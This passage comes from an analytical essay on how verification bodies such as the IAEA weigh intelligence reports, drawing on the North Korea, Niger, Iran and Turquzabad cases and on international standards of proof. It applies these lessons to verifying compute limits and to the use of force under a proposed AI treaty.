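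The images alone could have shown ordinary military buildings, as North Korea claimed. They were persuasive because the Agency already had evidence, independent of American intelligence, that North Korea's declaration was wrong. The Board called for access to both sites. North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found that the Agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material, and reported the matter to the Security Council. North Korea's refusal of access helped support this finding, which was narrower than an accusation that it had built a bomb. But inspectors never sampled the suspected waste, so they could not establish how much plutonium North Korea had made.

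### The Niger letters

Ten years later the Agency received a report it could disprove. American and British officials had been saying that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa, and the Agency asked for the evidence. In February 2003 the United States gave it documents about a sale of uranium by Niger, which had come from another government. According to the CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), the United States told the Agency when handing over the documents that it had concerns about their veracity.

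PNNL, an American national laboratory, interviewed Jacques Baute, who led the Agency's nuclear team for Iraq, for its interview collection *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*. He said that the documents ran to about a dozen pages and that, once he had a couple of hours with them, it was obvious something was wrong. One letter dated 2000, for example, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. VOA reported that the Agency also obtained correspondence from Niger's government and compared it with the suspect papers in format, contents and signatures. According to RFE/RL, Mohamed ElBaradei, the director general, told the Security Council on 7 March that the documents were "not authentic" and that outside experts agreed. The CIA did not dispute his conclusion.

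Baute says he was most disappointed that so many people had handled the documents before him without stopping them. He attributes this to analysts in national services shaping their work to please their superiors, who expected proof that Iraq had restarted its programme. The Agency had no such expectation to satisfy, and it could compare the letters with genuine correspondence that the forger couldn't alter.

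Baute's general method is to ask whether a new report fits the "coherent picture" that an agency has already built of a country. In Iraq, this helped his team recognise when defectors were repeating information that was years out of date. Used carelessly, it would lead an agency to repeat the error of the analysts who believed Curveball because he confirmed what they thought. To guard against this, Baute treats a report that contradicts the picture as a reason to investigate further, and for every report he considers a second scenario in which it contains a flaw.

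The forgery didn't prove that Iraq had never looked for uranium in Africa, and ElBaradei said he would examine any new evidence. The Agency's finding didn't stop the war either, and the invasion began less than two weeks after he spoke. But the case is a very clear test of the Agency's judgement, because it publicly rejected a document that it had reason to accept and that powerful members wanted to be genuine.

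### Iran's alleged weapons studies

The documents about Iran were much harder to judge. In 2005 the Agency learned that a member state had obtained more than 1,000 pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. They described work on uranium processing and high explosives, and on fitting a new payload into the nose of a missile. If the documents were genuine, Iran had been working on a nuclear weapon.

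In 2008 the Agency showed Iran some of this material. Iran replied with a 117-page assessment that confirmed some of the names of people, places and organisations but called the documents forgeries, concentrating on flaws in their form and format. The reply settled little, because a competent forger would have used real names and Iran would have denied the rest whether or not it was true. The Agency also had no obvious equivalent of Niger's letters to compare the documents with, because the organisations that could have supplied genuine correspondence were the ones under suspicion.

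In an annex to its November report on Iran, the IAEA (2011) judged its information to be "overall, credible" because it came from many independent sources that agreed about the technology, the people and the dates. One state had supplied technically complex documents that were consistent with each other and included the kind of routine correspondence that a real programme produces. Agency staff had questioned that state about its forensic tests and underlying sources. More than ten other states had provided procurement records, financial records and details of people's travel. The Agency had also used satellite images and inspections, and had interviewed people involved, including a leading member of the smuggling network that had sold nuclear technology to Iran.

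That judgement depends heavily on the sources being "independent". If intelligence services exchange reports, information from more than ten governments may come from far fewer than ten original sources, and the annex doesn't explain how the Agency ruled this out. The interviews are better evidence on this point, because the Agency's own staff could ask questions and compare the answers with what states had supplied. Another weakness is that the Agency judged the file "overall", so readers can't tell which of its claims are well supported and which rest on one document.

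Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the Agency, discusses several reasons outsiders had to doubt the documents (Jenkins, in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*). The journalist Gareth Porter had reported, citing a former German official, that they reached German intelligence through a member of the Mujahideen-e-Khalq, an exile group hostile to Iran's government. Jenkins adds that the Agency never showed Iran all of the material, and that the material contained errors nobody had explained satisfactorily. He suspects that some governments had a motive in late 2007 to produce material that would seem to corroborate the documents, but he accepts that there is no proof of fabrication.

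The Agency returned to the question in 2015, during the negotiations that produced the Iran nuclear deal and in the months afterwards. Iran gave written explanations, held technical meetings and let inspectors visit certain sites. This time the Agency assessed 12 areas separately. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) found that before the end of 2003 Iran had an organisation suitable for coordinating work on a nuclear explosive. Some activities continued later but were not coordinated. The work did not go beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills, according to the excerpts in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. The Agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009.

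The Agency found little support for some of the more alarming possibilities. It judged that the process for making uranium salts described in the documents was technically flawed and worse than what Iran already had in its declared programme. Such flaws would be expected in early work, but also in a forgery by someone without training in chemistry. A mine that the Agency had considered a possible secret source of uranium could not have produced a substantial amount before 2006. The Agency also found no indications of Iranian activities directly traceable to weapon designs from the smuggling network.

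World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* reported that the Board adopted a resolution on the assessment that December. The 2015 findings supported the central claim about an organised programme before 2004, but left open whether every document was genuine. They were more useful than the 2011 verdict because readers could see which accusations had held up.

### The stolen archive and the swipe samples

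On 30 April 2018 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced that Israeli agents had taken half a ton of secret documents from Iran about nuclear weapons work. Israel shared the documents with the Agency. In September Netanyahu complained to the UN General Assembly that the Agency had not asked Iran a single question about them or demanded to inspect any new site they revealed. He also said that Iran had a "secret atomic warehouse" in Tehran, and urged the Agency to visit it.

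The claim came from a government that wanted to end the nuclear deal. According to a Reuters story in The Jordan Times, an intelligence official from the United States, Israel's closest ally, called Netanyahu's account "somewhat misleading" because the building held nothing that would help Iran speed up banned work. Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, refused to be hurried. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano*, he said that the Agency "does not take any information at face value", sends inspectors only when needed, and does not discuss such information in public.

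Inspectors took swipe samples at the warehouse, in the Turquzabad district, early in 2019. In swipe sampling, an inspector wipes surfaces with a cotton cloth, and a laboratory searches the cloth for microscopic particles of uranium. The laboratory can tell whether the uranium is natural, enriched or depleted by measuring the isotopes in each particle. The samples contained particles of processed natural uranium, although Iran had never declared the site. The Agency did not find Iran's explanations credible.

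In January 2020 the Agency asked to visit two more undeclared locations. Iran refused, saying that papers based on the "fabricated information" of intelligence services gave the Agency no right to ask. That June the Board called on Iran to grant access. According to Maslov and Ustinov, this was the first safeguards resolution the Board had passed by vote in almost ten years, with Russia and China against and seven states abstaining. Iran let inspectors in that August and September. Samples from both locations contained uranium particles that came from human activity, though Iran had had more than half a year to clean up after the Agency asked for access.

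A positive sample can mislead because dust can travel between sites on a boot or a glove. Baute recalls that the Agency itself had contamination problems before it built a special clean laboratory. When a result doesn't fit a state's declaration, staff therefore look for a mislabelled sample, a laboratory error or cross-contamination before they raise it with the state. Particles that were really present at a site may also have an innocent explanation. In 2023 the Agency accepted that equipment from an old mine could explain the particles at Marivan, one of the two sites it had visited in 2020.

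In May 2025 the Agency concluded that Turquzabad and two other sites had been part of an undeclared nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the next day Israel began bombing Iran. It had taken more than six years to get from physical evidence to a formal finding, and the evidence addressed a narrower question than the one Netanyahu raised. The samples showed that someone had brought processed uranium to places where Iran had declared none, but they couldn't show who wrote the papers in the archive or whether Iran still intended to build a bomb.

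The Agency only had to decide whether one address was worth a visit, so it could act without first authenticating half a ton of paper. An address is much easier to test than an archive, and the particles at Turquzabad would have been the same whatever Israel's motives were.

### Russia's demand and the Agency's reply

Russia has objected for years to how much the Agency relies on intelligence. In October 2014, in a proposal Jenkins quotes, Russia's representative on the Board, Grigory Berdennikov, said that if the Secretariat uses any information other than the results of its own inspections, it should disclose the source and be ready to defend the information's credibility in an open discussion at the Board. He also proposed that accused states have the right to defend themselves publicly. He complained that under the Agency's approach, the Secretariat chose what to believe and the members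 had to trust its choice.

Maslov and Ustinov make the same case, claiming that the Board based almost all its findings of non-compliance on third-party information. They list six such findings: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The claim seems overstated. Romania's new government itself reported its predecessor's undeclared work, Libya had publicly renounced its weapons programme before the Board acted, and the North Korean case relied heavily on the Agency's own samples.

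Western governments dismissed the Russian proposal as micromanagement, and a senior American official accused Russia of trying to stop the Agency from using all the information available to it. Russia does have its own interests here. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) mentions that Moscow disliked how the Agency handled information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. But Russia's concern is reasonable, since the Niger letters show that governments do pass on forgeries.

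The problem with the Russian rule is that it requires disclosing where information came from. Some of the information on Iran may have come from people inside the country, and a state would stop sharing if it expected the Secretariat to name its sources to the Board. Tariq Rauf, who used to head the Agency's office for verification policy, says suppliers often insist that even their own identity stay secret. The 1993 meeting on North Korea came close to what Russia wants, since every Board member could see the images and knew whose satellites had taken them. That was possible because the United States was willing to reveal some of what its satellites could see, and because a satellite photograph doesn't put an informant in danger.

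Hibbs, a nuclear analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was less worried about disclosure than about vetting. He pointed out that a state may degrade a photograph before sharing it, to hide how good its cameras are, which makes the photograph harder to authenticate. He was writing after the Associated Press published a leaked graph that appeared to show an Iranian calculation of a nuclear explosion's yield. Officials from a country critical of Iran had leaked it to strengthen the case against Iran's programme. Hibbs thought the Agency had probably already seen the graph and debated whether it was genuine. He warned that handling such material carelessly would damage the Agency's credibility, and that in critical cases everything depends on the director general's judgement. ElBaradei rejected intelligence about Iraq and Amano accepted intelligence about Iran, and in both cases member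 states had little basis for assessing the decision except their opinion of the director general.

Rauf told Gevorgyan in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (2026) that intelligence, after close scrutiny, can justify asking a state questions, but that the Agency must find additional evidence before it goes further. He goes too far in saying that the Agency can't, by definition, verify intelligence independently, since it disproved the Niger letters and tested the claim about Turquzabad. But his rule seems right where nothing in a report can be checked, and it is close to the Agency's practice of approaching the state first. Asking questions first also warns the accused state, though this mattered little at the two Iranian sites because the particles remained.

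The Agency gives all these critics the answer Amano gave, that it takes nothing at face value and makes an independent assessment. The Niger case is good evidence that it does. But outsiders can't check this in general, because the Agency doesn't discuss individual reports or publish how many it rejects. Without exposing anyone, it could publish how many third-party reports it received each year, how many led to a question or a visit, and how many turned out to be right. When it relies on a report in a case before the Board, it could also state how many separate origins the evidence has and what checks it passed. This would give Russia less than it asked for, but members would have more to go on than the director general's reputation.

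Rauf also mentions a danger that better vetting can't remove. Military attacks on Iran in both 2025 and 2026 came soon after the Agency issued a report, and observers may assume that the reports prompted them. Rauf says this is not at all accurate, but an official who calls information "credible" can't control what a government does with that judgment.

### What could settle a dispute over a training run

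Nuclear inspectors can sometimes settle a dispute about a source by taking a sample. If the staff of an AI body could do the same, the problems of motive and secrecy discussed earlier would matter much less. The engineer's report, for example, left a 9% chance of a violation. Suppose a physical test is positive at 90% of sites with a violation and 1% of sites without one. A positive result would then raise the probability to 90%, and a negative result would lower it to 1%. With a weaker test, positive at 60% of sites with a violation and 20% of sites without one, a positive result would raise it only to 23%, and a negative result would lower it only to 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why a body with a weak test has to rely much more on its opinion of the source.

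Even nuclear measurements are sometimes too imprecise to test a claim. In 2011 inspectors at an Iranian laboratory measured 19.8 kilograms less natural uranium and waste than the 270.7 kilograms the operator had recorded. When the Agency re-evaluated the discrepancy in 2014, it judged that the difference was within the normal uncertainty of such accounts, and that any nuclear material available to Iran's weapons project would also have fallen within that uncertainty. Measurement therefore couldn't settle whether the project had ever had a few kilograms of uranium metal, as some member states alleged.

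A finished training run is harder still to verify, because it leaves no physical trace like a uranium particle. The electricity it used has dissipated as heat, and the chips look the same as before and can start other work a minute later. The main product is a file, which its owner can copy abroad or delete within hours. The parameters of DeepSeek's V3 take up roughly 700 gigabytes, so the whole model fits on a drive the size of a phone.

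Some evidence survives in the electricity company's meter readings, which it may keep for years and which the data centre's owner can't easily alter. On the earlier figures, a run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 1.1 million kilowatt-hours. If 10,000 chips did the work, the readings would show a load of about 16 megawatts for three days. That could confirm the engineer's dates and disprove an owner's claim that the hall was empty. The readings wouldn't show whether the chips were training a model or serving customers, and the owner of a large site could hide the extra load within its normal use.

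Inspectors who obtained the model itself would learn more, because they could count its parameters and test what it can do. A developer who claimed to have run only small experiments would have trouble explaining a very capable model. But inspectors would still have to estimate how much data the developer used. Developers can also train a model on another model's answers, which can produce a capable model with much less computing. And a copy of the file wouldn't show where or when it was trained.

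The closest proposed equivalent to a nuclear sample has to be set up in advance. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint, a short code computed from the parameters of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run. An inspector could later choose a stretch of that record, repeat the computation and check that the result matched the fingerprint on the chip. This could establish whether a known set of chips had done what their owner declared. It wouldn't help with chips that never had the feature or whose owner had disabled it, and someone hiding a run would use those chips.

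The chip is a better counterpart to uranium. Chips are physical, have serial numbers and come from a few manufacturers, so inspectors who reach the data hall in time can count them to settle whether it contains 10,000. But uranium particles at Turquzabad still incriminated Iran after the equipment had gone, whereas a hall whose owner has removed the chips contains only cables, cooling units and empty racks that could have held ordinary servers. An AI body would therefore need to arrive sooner than the Agency usually has. The Agency waited about seven months for access to the two sites in 2020 and still found particles, but the owner of a data hall could use that time to finish the training run, sell the chips and lease the building to someone else.

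Without a decisive test, the body would also learn less from its own experience. After Turquzabad, the Agency knew that one Israeli tip about a location had been good, and could consider this when judging the next one. Officials who visit a data hall and find nothing conclusive won't know whether the engineer was wrong or the owner removed the evidence before they arrived. They could investigate many such reports without learning which kinds of source to believe.

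## How much evidence each decision requires

In the earlier invented example, one good report puts the chance of a violation at 9%, and a second from an independent source raises it to 67%. What officials should do at either probability also depends on what happens if they are wrong. If they inspect a data hall where there was no violation, its owner loses a few days and perhaps some secrets, but if a government bombs it, people may die and a war may follow. The same report can therefore be strong enough evidence for an inspection but far too weak for an airstrike.

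### Weighing two mistakes

Officials can act when there is no violation, at a cost C, or they can fail to act on a real one, at a cost M. Suppose the probability of a violation is p. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, because it is a mistake only if the site is innocent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is the better choice when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to:

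p > C / (C + M)

Nobody has measured these harms, so the numbers here are invented and in arbitrary units. Suppose that missing a violation does 50 units of harm and a pointless inspection does 1. Officials should then inspect when the probability of a violation exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. If a mistaken military strike does 200 units of harm, the threshold for a strike is 200/250, or 80%.

Given these losses, reports that put the probability of guilt at 9% or 67% justify an inspection but not a strike. At 67%, a strike has an expected loss of 66, while doing nothing has an expected loss of 33. At 9%, a strike compares far worse with doing nothing. In the earlier example, a government that bombed every site with one report against it would hit 20 guilty sites and 199 innocent ones.

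Officials can also work out how strong the evidence has to be. The likelihood ratio they need is C/M divided by the prior odds of a violation, so it depends heavily on the base rate.

| Base rate | Ratio needed to inspect | Ratio needed to strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 200 | 4 | 800 |
| 1 in 20 | No report needed | 76 |

At a base rate of 1 in 200, a single report with a likelihood ratio of 20 has five times the ratio an inspection requires. Two independent reports of that strength have a combined ratio of 400, about half of what a strike requires. Three would have a combined ratio of 8,000, but only if no two shared a source or a mistake. Few accusations about a secret site will meet that condition.

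In the bottom row, violations are so common that officials should inspect without waiting for a report, but they may not have enough inspectors. All 219 reported sites in the example are above the 2% threshold, and the MIRI draft limits inspections to 20 a year per country, so the staff would have to rank the reports and start with the strongest.

The formula sets the threshold for military force too low because it compares a strike only with doing nothing. Usually a government could inspect first and strike later if it had to. Suppose inspectors always discover the truth, but there is a 10% chance that a real violator does its damage before they finish. At a 90% probability of a violation, an immediate strike has an expected loss of 20 (a 10% chance of a mistake with a loss of 200). Inspecting first has an expected loss of 5.5, which is 1 for the visit and 4.5 for the risk of being too late.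 Inspecting is therefore better even though 90% is above the formula's 80% threshold, and the threshold for an immediate strike rises to 97%. It falls to about 80% only if an inspection would certainly come too late.

The formula also assumes that a strike on a guilty site does no harm, but such a strike kills people and could start a war. If that harm is set at 40, the original 80% threshold rises to 95%, even without considering the option of inspecting first.

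### When the feared harm is extinction

People who think a hidden training run could kill everyone won't accept 50 as the value of M, the harm from missing one. If they keep the harm from a mistaken strike at 200 and raise M to 1,800, the threshold for a strike falls to 10%. If they raise M to 20,000, the threshold falls to 1%, and a single report giving a 9% chance of a hidden run is more than enough. Once M passes about 40,000, the threshold falls below the base rate of 1 in 200, and under the formula a data centre should be bombed even if no one has made an accusation against it.

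Scher and colleagues don't use this formula or name a probability at which force is justified, but they argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They point out that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere guard against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. A government that agreed could easily put a huge number into the calculation. The objection is that it could then justify using force on weak evidence, including evidence planted by a rival that knew how low the threshold was.

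I don't think the risk of extinction justifies this, though someone who fears extinction could argue that the stakes require it and that humanity would survive the tragedy of 199 wrecked data centres. My reasons don't depend on how bad extinction would be.

The 10% figure covers the whole future of AI development, not the danger from one data hall. A run slightly above the MIRI draft's limit would be smaller than some that companies have already completed, so it would be unlikely to produce superintelligence by itself. That could change if training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year, which is one reason they want to restrict research too. But M for one hall is still an enormous harm multiplied by what may be a very small probability.

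A mistaken strike could also cause a catastrophe, by starting a nuclear war or by destroying the agreement and restarting the race it was meant to stop. Suppose a hidden run would lead to catastrophe with probability *a* if nobody stopped it, and a mistaken strike would do so with probability *b*. If the two catastrophes are equally bad and far outweigh every other harm, their size cancels out and the threshold becomes *b* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.1% and *b* is 0.4%, the threshold is 80% again. If *a* is 10% and *b* is still 0.4%, it is about 4%.

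Saying that extinction is infinitely bad doesn't settle which choice makes it less likely, so people who disagree about using force should argue about a and b. A strike on a country without nuclear weapons probably has a much lower b, so a government following this reasoning would, uncomfortably, need less evidence to bomb a weak state than a strong one.

### What courts and investigators require

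Lawyers also vary the standard of proof with the decision. Aksenova and Bergsmo contrast criminal trials, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt, with other fact-finding missions, which have different aims and standards. *The Accountability Turn in Third Wave Human Rights Fact-Finding* ties an investigation's standard to "the intended use of the information gathered".

UN commissions of inquiry into human-rights abuses usually ask whether there are "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened. The commission on North Korea, which reported in 2014, considered this standard met when a reliable body of information, consistent with other material, would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe that it happened. The standard has no agreed numerical probability, but lawyers usually place it below the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

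The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) names whoever carried out a chemical attack when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" they did it. In April 2020 its investigators used this standard to find that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. A year later the member states suspended Syria's voting rights. The standard is fairly low for an accusation that leads to a penalty, though the investigators may have had much stronger evidence than it required.

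The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, is more demanding. In 1986 it ruled on Nicaragua's complaint that the United States had attacked its ports and backed the contra rebels. Much of the alleged conduct was secret, and the United States had stopped taking part in the case. The Court treated press reports "not as evidence capable of proving facts" but as material that could help corroborate other evidence. It warned that widespread reports may all come from one source, in which case they have "no greater value as evidence than the original source". Under that rule, analysts would have counted Curveball's hundred reports as one source.

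The Court also gave little weight to hearsay and refused to treat a witness's opinion about what had probably happened as evidence. It viewed ministers' testimony "with great reserve" unless it was undisputed or admitted something that hurt their own side. Under this approach, the engineer could testify that she saw 10,000 chips, but her belief that they were training a model wouldn't count as evidence.

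In *Congo v. Uganda* (2005), the Court said it would "treat with caution" evidence prepared specially for the case and "materials emanating from a single source". It preferred "contemporaneous evidence from persons with direct knowledge", and gave special attention to testimony that experienced judges had tested by cross-examination. The engineer has direct knowledge, but she is a single source, and nobody can cross-examine her if she stays anonymous. Evidence treated with caution can still count, because the Court left itself free to decide how much weight to give each item.

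The International Court of Justice (2007) set its highest standard of proof in *Bosnia v. Serbia*, a case about genocide. Bosnia argued that the balance of probabilities should be enough because it had to prove only a breach of a treaty. Serbia wanted proof that left no room for reasonable doubt. The court held that charges of "exceptional gravity" against a state require "fully conclusive" evidence that the acts occurred and that the state was responsible for them. For the separate charges of failing to prevent and punish genocide, it required "proof at a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation".

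The standard of proof made a large difference to the result. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), the judges found overwhelming evidence of mass killings across Bosnia, but conclusive proof of genocidal intent only at Srebrenica. They also held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins much earlier, when it learns of a serious risk. A state that waited for conclusive evidence of a massacre would act too late to prevent it.

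The judges were equally careful about findings that others had made for a different purpose. The Court gave no weight to decisions by the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia to issue international arrest warrants, which required only "reasonable grounds". The Court cited the trial of the Bosnian Serb politician Momčilo Krajišnik. Halfway through, the tribunal refused to dismiss the genocide charge because the prosecution's evidence could have supported a conviction, but at the end it acquitted him of genocide. The Court did treat the tribunal's findings after a full trial as "highly persuasive".

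An AI body would need the same discipline. If its council orders an inspection based on a 9% chance of a violation, the order adds no evidence against the site. A government that later cites the order as proof is counting the original report twice.

### A ladder for AI reports

A verification body could rank its decisions by how much evidence each requires. The thresholds below are calculated from the formula using invented costs, so they illustrate only how far apart the requirements might be.

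| Decision | What officials need to believe | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Record the report | It concerns something the agreement covers | None |
| Ask for an explanation | The claim is specific enough to answer | 0.2% |
| Inspect | There may be a violation that a visit could reveal | 2% |
| Find a violation | A particular party broke a particular rule | 90% |
| Impose sanctions | The state is responsible and has not put it right | 90%, including for responsibility |
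| Use force | The danger is grave and nothing slower would stop it | 97%, or 80% if an inspection would be too late |

Recording a report takes little effort and does little harm, provided the staff can keep it secret. Even a weak report may matter later, because a second one can raise the probability from 9% to 67%, but only if somebody kept the first.

Asking the accused a question also has a low cost (the table assumes 0.1), but it warns them. The warning hardly matters if the site is too big to move. But the owner of a small hall could remove the chips in the five days that the MIRI draft allows for an answer, so officials may sometimes do better to inspect without asking.

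Suppose 80% of guilty states would refuse to let inspectors in, and 20% of innocent ones would too, perhaps to protect military secrets. A refusal then has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a 9% chance of guilt to 29% and a 67% chance to 89%. The Court faced a milder version of this problem when Serbia blacked out parts of its defence council's records. It declined to demand full copies, but noted Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw its own conclusions. Under the MIRI draft, a state that refuses an approved inspection also violates its duty to give access. The Executive Council could find that violation without deciding whether there was a hidden run, much as the IAEA's Board did with North Korea in 1993.

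A formal finding needs 90% confidence when a strike could need only 80%, because a finding can usually wait. If inspectors are already watching the site, another month of investigation may do only 5 units of harm. If a false finding would do 45, the threshold is 45/(45 + 5), or 90%. This also helps explain why the International Court of Justice could insist on conclusive evidence in 2007, almost 12 years after Srebrenica, when a slower judgment would not have prolonged the killing.

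Sanctions against a state also require evidence that its government knew about the violation, because a company may have hidden the chips from it. If officials are 90% sure that the hall broke the rules and, given that, 70% sure that the government knew, they should be only 63% sure of both. They could still order the company to give up its chips. Force requires evidence for the most claims: that the chips are training a dangerous AI system, that the system is close to completion, and that a strike could stop it without a copy surviving elsewhere.

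### Force on "credible evidence"

Article XII of the MIRI draft lets one state skip most of these steps and use force on "credible evidence", with a review only afterwards.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unstated. They spell it out because they think deterrence is essential to the agreement and works better when governments know what to expect. A leader who believes superintelligence would be wonderful has no reason to fear building it, but might still fear losing the data centre. They also argue that states will protect themselves whatever a treaty contains, so it is better to write down some limits. Article XII rules out annexing territory or changing a regime, and the operation must end once the threat has gone.

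Their best argument is that a country could use the AI chips the draft leaves in existence to break out of the agreement and build superintelligence before others had time to respond. Domestic law also allows action on weaker evidence in emergencies. For example, a police officer may shoot someone she reasonably believes is about to kill, on less evidence than a jury would need to convict that person of attempted murder.

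The analogy is weaker than it looks because the officer can see the gun, while a government with the engineer's report doesn't know what the chips are running or whether it will soon be dangerous. The draft counts any unauthorised run above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. That rule may be useful for banning such runs, but it doesn't change how dangerous a particular run is.

Because the draft leaves "credible" undefined, each government would apply its own threshold. A government that puts the harm of missing a violation at 20,000 could honestly call evidence credible when it implies only a 9% chance of a violation, while the country it bombed would call the same evidence a rumour. The other parties, including the target, promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as provocative or retaliate against it. But they will disagree about whether the action was proper,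 and a government whose territory has just been bombed is unlikely to wait for the Council's opinion.

Article XII also has a legal problem. It invokes the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Governments have long disagreed about whether this right covers imminent attacks, and a hidden training run is further still from an armed attack. Parties to the agreement might accept a broader reading among themselves, but Article XII also allows strikes on countries that never signed.

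Scher and colleagues support Article XII with examples of states using force or sabotage against weapons programmes, including the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Their list leaves out the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which is the clearest warning about this kind of clause because the invading governments also said they had credible evidence.

In two smaller cases, a council reviewing a military strike within a few weeks would have had little evidence to judge. In August 1998, American cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan after US officials said that a soil sample taken nearby contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. No international inspector had visited first, and the United States never published proof that the factory had made weapons. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites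 a week after a reported chemical attack on Douma, before OPCW inspectors had reached the town. Almost five years later, investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe Syria's air force had carried out the attack, which the Syrian government of the time and Russia denied.

A review under Article XII could be harder still, because a successful strike may destroy the chips and logs that would show whether it was justified. The acting state must publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping, but it doesn't have to publish or hand over its evidence. The Council is supposed to check compliance with the whole article, but the draft provides for penalties only if the Council finds that the action "was not necessary, proportionate, or properly targeted", and doesn't mention evidence that turned out to be worthless. The draft could require the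 state to deposit its evidence with the technical body, sealed if necessary, before it acts. Reviewers could then judge what the state knew at the time, and the state couldn't improve its case afterwards.

Supporters of Article XII can still point out that the United States and China can each block an inspection of their own sites, so a rival that suspects one of them may have no peaceful way to check. The power to strike alone is most useful against these two countries, but a strike on either also carries the greatest risk of nuclear war. A government would seldom need to act alone against most other countries, because Washington and Beijing could agree to send inspectors, who would have a right of access within 24 hours.

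## What existing treaties fix and what they leave to procedure

Negotiators have faced the problem of judging whether reports are credible before. The treaties on nuclear tests and chemical weapons specify who can request an inspection and how many votes it takes to approve or stop one. The rules for nuclear safeguards, torture inquiries and UN investigations of chemical attacks leave much more to the people who apply them.

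### Which evidence can support a request

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would prohibit all nuclear explosions, has the most exact rule on evidence. Negotiators finished it in 1996, but it can't enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and several haven't. Under Article IV of the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run the treaty, a state asking for an on-site inspection must rely on data from the treaty's monitoring network, on "relevant technical information obtained by national technical means of verification", or on both. The network's stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the sea and air, and radioactive material.

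The clause on national technical means was controversial. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary that gives the American view, says some states wanted to exclude such evidence because they expected the countries with the best satellites and sensors to use them in a discriminatory way. Others would have admitted the evidence but treated inspection requests based on it differently from those based on the shared network. The United States insisted that states could use their own means both to check compliance and to justify an inspection.

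The Americans won on the main point, but the treaty requires states to obtain the information in line with "generally recognized principles of international law". Some of the reluctant states also added a reference to "respect for the sovereignty of States" in the general clause on national technical means. In the American view this changed nothing, because those principles already included respect for sovereignty. A state that suspected its accuser of hacking or illegal overflights might read it differently. Article IV has no separate procedure for deciding whether a state obtained its evidence lawfully, so Council members would presumably settle this when they vote on the inspection.

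The list excludes testimony, which is neither network data nor technical information, so a request could not be based on the account of a scientist who had worked on a secret test. Her account could still influence the Council's vote, but only if a state had already filed a request on other grounds. Before the vote, the director general must give the Council any additional information that a state party provides about the event, along with anything else he considers relevant.

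The treaty loses fairly little by leaving out witnesses because its monitoring network is so good. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) cites a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that a state wanting 90% confidence of evading the seismic stations would have to keep an underground test below the equivalent of 100 tons of explosive. Nobody has a comparable network for training runs. Under a list like this one, the engineer who saw 10,000 undeclared chips could not have triggered an inspection.

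A protocol to the treaty requires an inspection request to include the estimated place and time of the explosion, the boundaries of the area to inspect, and all the data on which the request relies. The last requirement is awkward for a state whose best evidence is secret. Chalmers and Wingo add that other states may not understand or trust such evidence even if they see it.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention has no list of admissible evidence. A state that wants a challenge inspection must supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern, which could include a defector's account, a customs record or a newspaper photograph. The director general checks that the request has the required contents and helps the state add anything missing. Only states can make requests under either treaty, so a witness has to persuade a government to take up her case.

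### Votes to start an inspection and votes to stop one

The test-ban negotiators disagreed for a long time about whether an inspection should go ahead if the Council did nothing. Some wanted a "red light" system, in which an inspection would go ahead unless the Council voted against it before a deadline. Others wanted a "green light" system, in which no inspection could start until the Council had voted for it, and some of them wanted that vote to require a two-thirds majority. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the compromise that allowed the treaty to be concluded was a green light requiring 30 affirmative votes.

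The Council would have 51 members, and the 30 votes needed for an inspection are halfway between a simple majority (26) and two-thirds (34). Abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against, so 22 members can block an inspection by abstaining or staying away, even if no member thinks the accused is innocent.

An inspection is hard to stop once it has begun. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection continues unless a majority of the whole Council votes within 72 hours to end it. The inspectors need a new majority vote to drill for radioactive samples or to stay beyond the usual 60 days (for up to 70 more). If they recommend stopping, the inspection ends unless two-thirds of the Council object. The negotiators therefore required the broadest support when the evidence would be weakest, and required approval again for the most intrusive steps.

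The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a red-light procedure, in which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Council members vote against it within 12 hours. The Council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. Neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. If both have seats, the 31 votes must come from the other 39 members, and nine abstentions would be enough for the inspection to go ahead.

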